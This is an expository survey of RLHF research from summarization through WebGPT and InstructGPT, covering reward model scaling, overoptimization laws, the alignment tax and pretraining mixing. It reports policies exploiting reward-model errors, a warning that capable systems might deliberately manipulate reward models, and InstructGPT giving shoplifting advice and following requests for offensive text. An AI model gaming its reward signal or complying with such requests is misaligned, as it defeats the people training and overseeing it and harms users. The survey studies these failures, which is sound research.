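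Other groups have since reproduced the training with the comparisons that OpenAI released. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) found that human judges preferred PPO's summaries to those of an SFT model of the same size more than 70% of the time, for models of 6 and 20 billion parameters. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds each. Win rates against the Reddit posters' own summaries again rose with model size, although the judge was GPT-3.5 rather than a person. Neither project paid for an equal amount of good demonstrations, so their results confirm the gain over SFT but don't show what caused it.

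### From Reddit to news

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far the training carried over to other texts by giving news articles to models that had learned to summarize only Reddit posts. The table shows average quality ratings on the 7-point scale. The first four models have 6.7 billion parameters, and T5, a Google model, has 11 billion.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Quality |
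|---|---|---|
| Base model, with example summaries in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human references | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

After supervised training on Reddit summaries, the 6.7B model was slightly worse at summarizing news than the base model with a few examples in its prompt. Reinforcement learning on Reddit then raised its rating on news by 0.84, almost to the level of a model trained on news summaries. The gain for the 1.3B model was 0.60. The tuned 6.7B model's summaries were 48 characters longer than the supervised model's, which perhaps accounts for 0.2 to 0.4 of the 0.84, judging by how ratings rose with length within each model. The remaining gain suggests that the human comparisons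 taught the model something about summaries in general, such as what to include, while supervised training had taught it more about how people write on Reddit.

Labellers again preferred an article's first three sentences to the human reference summary, as the 2019 labellers had. This time the researchers looked into it, and out of 143 comparisons they found 20 where the labeller had strongly preferred the three sentences. In 13 of these the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers had been reasonable, so the similar preference in 2019 was probably not due entirely to careless labelling.

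### What a larger reward model learns

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would raise accuracy by 3.3 points, slightly less than doubling the model size twice. Since each reward model was a modified language model, this is further evidence that pretraining supplied much of the ability to judge summaries. The 6.7B reward model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single labeller.

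The 6.7B reward model was also sensitive to small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, it scored the shorter version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time.

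The larger reward model fixed some of these weaknesses but not all. In one test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers weren't asking for advice. The 1.3B model scored the correct summary higher only 34% of the time, perhaps because so many writers in the training data do ask for advice, while the 6.7B model did so 75% of the time. In another test, the models scored a post's title against the same title written twice. The larger model preferred the single title only 58% of the time, against 85% for the smaller one. A policy trained hard enough to raise its score can learn to exploit such mistakes.

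### When the score stops meaning anything

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against a reward model by training a series of policies on an early version of it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the predicted quality kept rising while the real quality fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgement.

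The worst policy in the series had moved about 250 nats from the SFT model. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so that is more than 5 nats per token, which made a typical token well over a hundred times as likely as under the SFT model. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy produced a complaint about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, ending with a plea for help. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge followed the same template, with the landlord as the one who postpones. The summaries still kept the rough gist of each post, whereas GPT-2 trained without a penalty in 2019 produced gibberish.

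The researchers also compared ROUGE, the word-overlap score, with a reward model as a way to choose summaries. They ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3B SFT model. As n grew, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they chose by ROUGE.

Mapping this effect in detail with human labels would cost too much, because each point on the curve takes many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured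 the gold score during the process.

Two formulas fit the results. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, was

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty. In both formulas $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down.

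Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, and at 25 nats the policy would be no better than at the start. Halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it to four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

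Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't.

### Why quality falls, and what the policy's size changes

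Random errors in the reward model cannot explain a fall in quality by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both following bell curves with mean zero. Then an answer with proxy score $s$ has an expected true quality of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is real, so true quality still rises with the score. True quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

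Collecting fresh labels along the way should reduce this problem. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and gets a new reward model at each, every stage contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

The gain over a single stage is $\beta d \log k$, assuming that the constants stay the same at each stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

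They tested the KL penalty and found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. With a stronger penalty, the policy settled closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same as without a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the settings of PPO, which already limits how fast the policy changes by capping each update.

A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization against the same reward model. But the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical, so the stronger base model was no quicker to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues caution that more capable systems might manipulate a reward model deliberately, which could break these trends. Their gold model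 also replaces the labellers, so the experiment leaves out labellers' own errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods overoptimize too, even though they don't use a separate reward model. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length in the training objective didn't eliminate the overoptimization. Standard reward models are still vulnerable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared one with two alternatives in a best-of-n test up to $n = 405$, and the standard model picked the answers with the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores.

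The missing piece in the 2022 formulas was how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simple picture in which each possible answer has a quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, they involve at most $2M$ different answers, and one cannot expect to do better than the best of those. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. A KL divergence of $K$ nats separately limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together,

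$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. The sensible KL budget grows with the logarithm of the data, and going beyond it risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues checked the data half of the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. They used no human labels and trained no policies, leaving both to future work.

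### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, took on a task that labellers could not easily judge, since checking the summary of a novel means reading the novel. They used a simple version of amplification, one of the proposals that had motivated the GPT-2 experiments. A fixed procedure cut the book into passages, and the model summarized each one. It then summarized groups of those summaries, repeating the process until it had a single summary of the book. A labeller only had to compare a short summary with the passage or summaries it was based on. Collecting labels for whole books instead would have cost more than 50 times as much per label.

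The base models were GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate and then compared pairs of its outputs. These comparisons were then used to train the model further with PPO and a KL penalty. Training began with passages from the openings of books and moved to the higher levels once those summaries looked reasonable.

For the final test, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in pretraining. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best 175B model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. Some human summaries received the same scores, but human summaries scored much higher on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and errors in lower-level summaries carried into higher-level ones. In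 a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, but the model, which was given only that passage, reported a marriage proposal.

Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation at 175 billion parameters, and by a smaller margin at 6 billion. This fits the idea that a better base model can make more use of feedback, but the models trained with reinforcement learning had also received many more labels than those trained by imitation. Wu and colleagues therefore ran the control that the Reddit project lacked. They used only 6-billion-parameter models and passages from the start of a book, and had the same trained labellers write the demonstrations and make the comparisons.

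With 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the tuned model was about as good as one that imitated 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it was significantly better than one that imitated 20,000. A comparison was therefore about as useful as a demonstration when there was little data, and more useful when there was more. Each comparison also took a third as long as a demonstration, so the first tuned model needed as much labour as 6,700 demonstrations, a third less than the model trained on 10,000.

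This result is the best evidence from the period that reinforcement learning adds something that spending the same money on imitation would not. It also suggests collecting examples first and comparisons second, because comparisons became more valuable only after several thousand good examples had brought the policy to a decent standard. The result covers only one task at one model size.

### Answers from the web

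In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to look up information on the web. The model received a question and the text of a web page, and issued commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When it had collected enough quotations, it wrote an answer that cited them. The citations were meant to help labellers, who could check a claim against a quoted source much more easily than they could research it from scratch. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

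GPT-3 could already read a page and compose an answer, but it had not been trained on the browser's commands, so a policy that started from the base model would have produced few valid actions to reinforce. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and fine-tuned models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on them. They also gathered about 21,500 comparisons of answers and used 16,000 of them to train the reward models.

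The best system was the 175B model with best-of-64 sampling and no reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. New judges, given only brief instructions, preferred its answers to the forum's top-voted ones 69% of the time. Citations were removed for this second comparison so that the judges could not easily tell which answers were the model's.

Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3 alone, so the larger base models benefited more from the browser and the training. WebGPT could still repeat false claims from unreliable sources, as when the best model answered that a wish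 can come true "by the power of thought".

The reward model's size affected its accuracy differently in this project than in the Reddit one. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.8 points of accuracy, while doubling the reward model's parameters added only about 0.4. The trends with size were noisy, and nobody has shown why the two tasks differ, but the benefit of a larger reward model evidently varies by task.

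### Reinforcement learning or best-of-n

WebGPT allows the most direct comparison of best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, because both used the same reward model and started from the same imitation-trained model. In the 175-billion-parameter version, people preferred best-of-64 answers to the imitation-trained model's answers 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning policy's answers to them 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-n alone.

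The Bradley-Terry model can be used to combine these figures with the 56% win rate over the demonstrators. The log-odds of 0.56 are 0.24 and those of 0.68 are 0.75, so plain imitation scores 0.24 − 0.75 = −0.51 against the demonstrators, a win rate of about 37%. The same calculation gives about 45% for reinforcement learning. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different sets of comparisons, but they suggest that the system outperformed its demonstrators only with best-of-n.

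Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and then judge which were useful, an advantage that has little to do with the quality of the policy. The reward model was trained mostly on outputs from imitation and best-of-n, so reinforcement learning may have exploited its errors more easily. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports a similar effect in recent models, where training on problems with checkable answers lowers the quality of best-of-n when $n$ is large. The paper proposes rewarding the best of several samples instead.

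The gap was smaller in summarization. Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n gave summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from the SFT model. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern with their gold model, and reinforcement learning eventually peaked at a slightly higher gold score. PPO's many small updates can increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward, so it is better to compare the two methods at equal reward than at equal KL divergence.

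The main argument for reinforcement learning here is that it needs less computation than best-of-64, which required 64 browsing sessions for every question. Nakano and colleagues found a moderate number of samples efficient, about 4 for the smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest. When there was only enough computation for one answer, reinforcement learning was the better choice, with a 58% win rate over imitation.

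Reinforcement learning originally had a much larger lead over imitation. Much of that lead disappeared once the researchers properly tuned the imitating model by adjusting how many times it trained on the demonstrations and how much randomness it used when writing.

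## 2022: InstructGPT and the move from one task to any instruction

OpenAI's summarizers and its web-browsing model each did a single job. In 2022, OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on the range of requests its customers made and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Tuning lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning.

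### One policy for every request

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers send prompts from their own software, and through a web page called the Playground. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground. About 46% of the prompts in the reward model's data were requests for a new piece of text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas, and only 4% were requests for summaries. The paper's sample prompts include requests for rap lyrics about a news article, the name of the programming language in a piece of Java code, and a Spanish translation of a sentence.

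Because the prompts were so varied, tuning depended heavily on what the base model had learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can improve a policy's Spanish translations only if the policy sometimes produces good ones. The roughly 13,000 demonstrations were far too few to teach a network Spanish, Java and the conventions of rap, but GPT-3's pretraining data already included a great deal of all three. The reward model needed the same breadth because it had to score the answers.

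At first, customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI asked its labellers to write some. These included arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on the uses people had described when applying for API access. OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations alone and put it in the Playground in January 2021, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Customers then supplied instructions by using it. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, removed personal information from the training prompts, and kept customers in the test set out of the training data.

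### From rankings to a reward

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the models' answers. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognized offensive or sensitive text and how often they agreed with the researchers. The table shows the training data for each stage.

| Stage | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | What labellers supplied |
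|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so a labeller who ranks four answers provides 6 and one who ranks nine provides 36. The reward model's loss averages the usual pairwise loss over all of them. The comparisons in a ranking overlap, since each answer appears in $K-1$ of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together and trained on them one by one, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation, because the network read each of nine answers only once instead of processing 36 pairs separately.

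Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, but used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A 175B reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which was also a problem for PPO's value function because it starts as a copy of the reward model. Using 175B networks for both would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed, and in early tests the 6B reward model produced equally strong policies. Because the three policies shared a reward model, differences between them could not come from differences in their rewards.

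The PPO policy started as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for two epochs on the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. It then trained for 256,000 episodes, or about eight per prompt. The same fine-tuned model was the reference model, and $\beta$ was set to 0.02. Human ratings of the 1.3B policy were best when $\beta$ was around 0.01 or 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2.

### What prompting, SFT and PPO each added

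GPT-3 follows instructions better after a few worked examples, so a fair test has to include some in the prompt. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best examples to put before the instruction, and the team kept the set that the reward model scored highest. The table shows how often labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to this version of GPT-3 and to other models of the same size, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

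| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% |

Adding worked examples to the prompt alone closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, measured in log-odds. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against plain GPT-3 (log-odds of 1.73) and 71% against GPT-3 with worked examples (0.90). When the researchers compared each model with the SFT model, the ranking from worst to best was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples, SFT and PPO.

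The improvement from SFT is harder to estimate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the figures of 71% and 73% would imply that SFT is slightly worse than good prompting, which contradicts the direct comparisons. Chance could explain this, since the margins of error are 4 and 2 points respectively. The labellers' choices may also not fit a single scale of quality.

The 73% win rate over SFT probably overstates what reinforcement learning contributed. The SFT model was trained on only 1,430 customer prompts, while PPO used 31,144, and the test prompts also came from customers. Labellers had also ranked answers to 33,207 prompts by then, and the SFT model got almost no benefit from that work. As with the Reddit summaries, nobody trained a model on demonstrations that had taken as much work to collect as the comparisons.

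FLAN and T0, two large collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, offered a way to teach a model to follow instructions without hiring labellers. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one 175B GPT-3 on each, using about a million examples, and chose the versions that their reward model scored highest. These models performed about as well as GPT-3 prompted with worked examples. They lost to the SFT model more than 70% of the time, although it had learned from only about 13,000 demonstrations. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because the FLAN model's reward stopped rising after 400,000 examples.

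The researchers attribute the difference to the choice of tasks. Academic datasets consist mostly of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The comparison therefore shows which training data suited OpenAI's customers. It does not show whether reinforcement learning is better than supervised learning, or whether InstructGPT would also win on the tasks in FLAN.

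Labellers also recorded specific faults. On closed-domain tasks, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, averaged over the three model sizes. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits, such as "two paragraphs or less", more often than GPT-3.

The evidence on truthfulness in general is weaker. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, an automatic grader rated 25% of GPT-3's answers and 69% of InstructGPT's as both true and informative. The grader exaggerated the improvement, though human graders still found a smaller, significant one. The 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In the preprint, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the NeurIPS version they wrote only "more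 often".

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 received worked examples. GPT-3 still scored higher on French-to-English translation with worked examples (39.9 BLEU to 27.7) and on a multiple-choice test of common sense (79% to 56%), so the preference does not mean that the smaller model was more capable. Customers mostly wanted a direct attempt at what they had asked for, and a small model that made one was more useful to them than a large model that often continued the prompt instead.

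### The alignment tax

Preference tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training. The usual name for this loss is the alignment tax, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the difference between the scores before and after tuning:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \text{score}(\text{base model}) - \text{score}(\text{tuned model}).$$

Ouyang and colleagues ran a range of public tests and saw the clearest losses on four. SQuAD has questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. DROP has questions that require counting or comparing, such as which age group in a city was the second largest. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. The fourth test is translation from French to English. The table gives the scores of the 175B models, as BLEU for translation, percentage correct for HellaSwag, and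 word overlap with the right answer for SQuAD and DROP. PPO-ptx, the version with pretraining mixed in, became InstructGPT.

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
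| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

On SQuAD with worked examples, plain PPO lowered the score by almost 18 points. The drop varied with model size, and some scores on other tests went up.

Not all of the tax is lost ability. On DROP without worked examples, SFT alone cut the score from 27.5 to 15.8, but with worked examples the SFT model scored slightly higher than GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the task. One likely reason for the drop is the form of its answers. The right answer to a DROP question may be just "25 to 44", and a full sentence that contains it overlaps less with the reference. Answer form can't explain the whole tax, because PPO's scores stayed well below GPT-3's on three of the four tests even when worked examples showed the expected form. It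 also doesn't affect HellaSwag, where the score depends on which continuation the model gives the highest probability.

OpenAI worried about the alignment tax because people have a reason to use the less safe version of a model if the safer one is worse at tasks they care about.

### Mixing pretraining into reinforcement learning

PPO-ptx adds the pretraining objective to the usual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

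The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over customers' prompts and the policy's answers. In the second part, $z$ is a text from $D$, GPT-3's pretraining dataset, and this part increases as the policy assigns that text a higher probability. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two parts. For each update, the researchers computed the PPO gradient, then the pretraining gradient, and added them.

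InstructGPT's training used eight pretraining texts for every PPO episode, about 2 million in all, which doubled the training time. With only four per episode, the policy often became steadily worse at predicting web text. On the 1.3B model, a pretraining weight $\gamma$ of 20 or more removed the decline in performance on SQuAD and DROP, and 27.8 worked well enough at all three model sizes. Adding the pretraining texts hardly changed the labellers' preferences.

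At 175 billion parameters, PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and matched it on SQuAD with worked examples, but still lagged behind it on translation and DROP. PPO-ptx also became less effective at preventing such losses with longer training. When the researchers doubled the number of episodes for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

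Strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it started, did not fully restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tested this seemingly simpler remedy on the 1.3B model, with GPT-3 as the reference model, and raised $\beta$ as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. This sharply reduced the reward. Using the fine-tuned starting model as the reference gave similar results.

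One reason is that the two terms apply to different texts. The KL penalty covers only answers to customers' prompts, so an update that improves the policy's brainstorming can damage its French without raising the penalty. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text and counteracts updates that make the policy worse at predicting that text.

The two terms also measure distance in opposite directions. The pretraining term can be rewritten as

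$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\log \pi(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\log D(z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(D, \pi),$$

where $D(z)$ is the probability of the text in the collection. The policy has no influence on the first term on the right, so raising the left side means lowering $\mathrm{KL}(D,\pi)$, whereas the usual penalty lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$. Suppose that a sentence has two equally common continuations in the collection, that the reference model has learned this, and that the policy now gives one of them a probability of only one in a million. The usual penalty is 0.69 nats, because the policy almost never writes the continuation it has abandoned. In the other direction the divergence is 6.2 nats, because the abandoned continuation still makes up half the data. The pretraining term is therefore much better at stopping a policy from dropping things it used to do. The InstructGPT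 experiments changed the texts and the direction together, so they can't show which mattered more.

More recent work on tasks with checkable answers supports a similar remedy. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 8 billion parameters that lose the ability to solve problems they had solved earlier in the same training run. They used replay, storing the policy's correct answers and training it to reproduce them, which lowers the KL divergence in the same direction as PPO-ptx. With replay, an 8B model's accuracy on each competition mathematics problem fell from its peak by an average of 4.5 points instead of 17.5, and its final accuracy was 41.3% instead of 34.4%. A KL penalty towards the base model prevented less forgetting than replay on mathematics. On coding problems, where the base model could already solve nearly everything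 in 64 attempts, the penalty preserved most of that ability. The study measured forgetting within the training task, whereas the alignment tax concerns other tasks.

Two other results are harder to reconcile with InstructGPT. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets, whichever training method is used. If that held for InstructGPT, a strong enough KL penalty should have prevented the forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, mainly because the policy learns from its own outputs. In InstructGPT, however, plain PPO lost more performance than SFT on SQuAD, DROP and translation. PPO may have moved the model further from the base model, since it optimized a learned reward for 256,000 episodes after a round of fine-tuning, but this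 is a guess without KL divergences for the finished models.

Developers kept using the idea behind PPO-ptx. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced a trillion-parameter model, and a technical summary of the paper lists a "PTX loss" in the reinforcement learning stage, used to preserve what the model had learned from high-quality pretraining data. The alignment tax also persists. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a frequent side effect of preference tuning and reduces it by leaving out risky comparisons, identified partly by the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers.

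### French, Swedish and code

At least 96% of the tuning data was in English and little of it was code, but InstructGPT still followed some instructions in other languages and some about code. GPT-3 had responded to the French request for a frog story with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote a story in French. Asked in Swedish for the same story, it wrote mostly in English but kept calling the frog "the groda", the Swedish word. It also explained, almost correctly, that the list in a piece of code stored binomial coefficients.

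Tuning can hardly have taught the model French, so this fits OpenAI's view that tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. The tendency to treat a prompt as a request seems to have carried over, and the Swedish story suggests that the tendency to write in English did too. The evidence is thin because the researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurs, though they did not pick among the outputs.

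This kind of transfer matters for safety because people cannot supervise a model on every task it might perform. If a model learns to follow instructions in general, a modest amount of feedback could guide its behaviour in far more situations than the labellers see.

### Socks, pumpkins and shoplifting

InstructGPT often answered questions as if their false premises were true. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few such questions.

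InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. Asked what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, it gave a long reply about unpredictable factors and listed "completely obliterating it" last among several possible outcomes. The likely cause is that labellers were instructed to reward humility about uncertain answers, and the reward model apparently learned to score hedging highly in general. InstructGPT also had trouble with prompts that combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films from the 1930s set in France.

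The most serious failures came from following instructions even when the output was harmful. The researchers asked the 175B models to complete sentences, many already offensive, and an automatic classifier scored their completions for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
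| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

GPT-3's output barely changed with either instruction. InstructGPT followed both, so tuning made the model less harmful when users asked for respectful text and more harmful when they asked for toxic text. On two tests of social bias, it was no better than GPT-3. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave advice that included switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

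OpenAI had in effect trained the model to do this. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The researchers left refusals for later work, partly because a model that learns to refuse may also start refusing harmless requests.

### Whose preferences, and on which prompts

The test prompts used to measure the win rates suited the tuned models. Most came from users of an earlier InstructGPT, who wrote instructions because the model followed them. To check whether this affected the results, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar, though the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse. Even these customers were an unusual group, because for most of the project they came from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees.

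The labellers who judged the final models had also produced the training data. A second group, who had produced none of it, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often, so the models had learned more than the particular preferences of 40 people. A reward model trained on data from four fifths of the labellers also predicted the choices of the remaining fifth almost as accurately as those of the labellers who supplied the data (69.6% against 72.4%). But the second group came from the same two companies as the first and worked on the same kind of task.

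Neither check tested whether the wider public would share the labellers' preferences. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but most comparisons got only one label, so the data rarely showed where people disagreed. The labellers also had to guess from the prompt alone what each customer wanted. A win rate of 85% means that these labellers, following these instructions, usually preferred InstructGPT's response. The customer might have disagreed, and both responses might have been bad.

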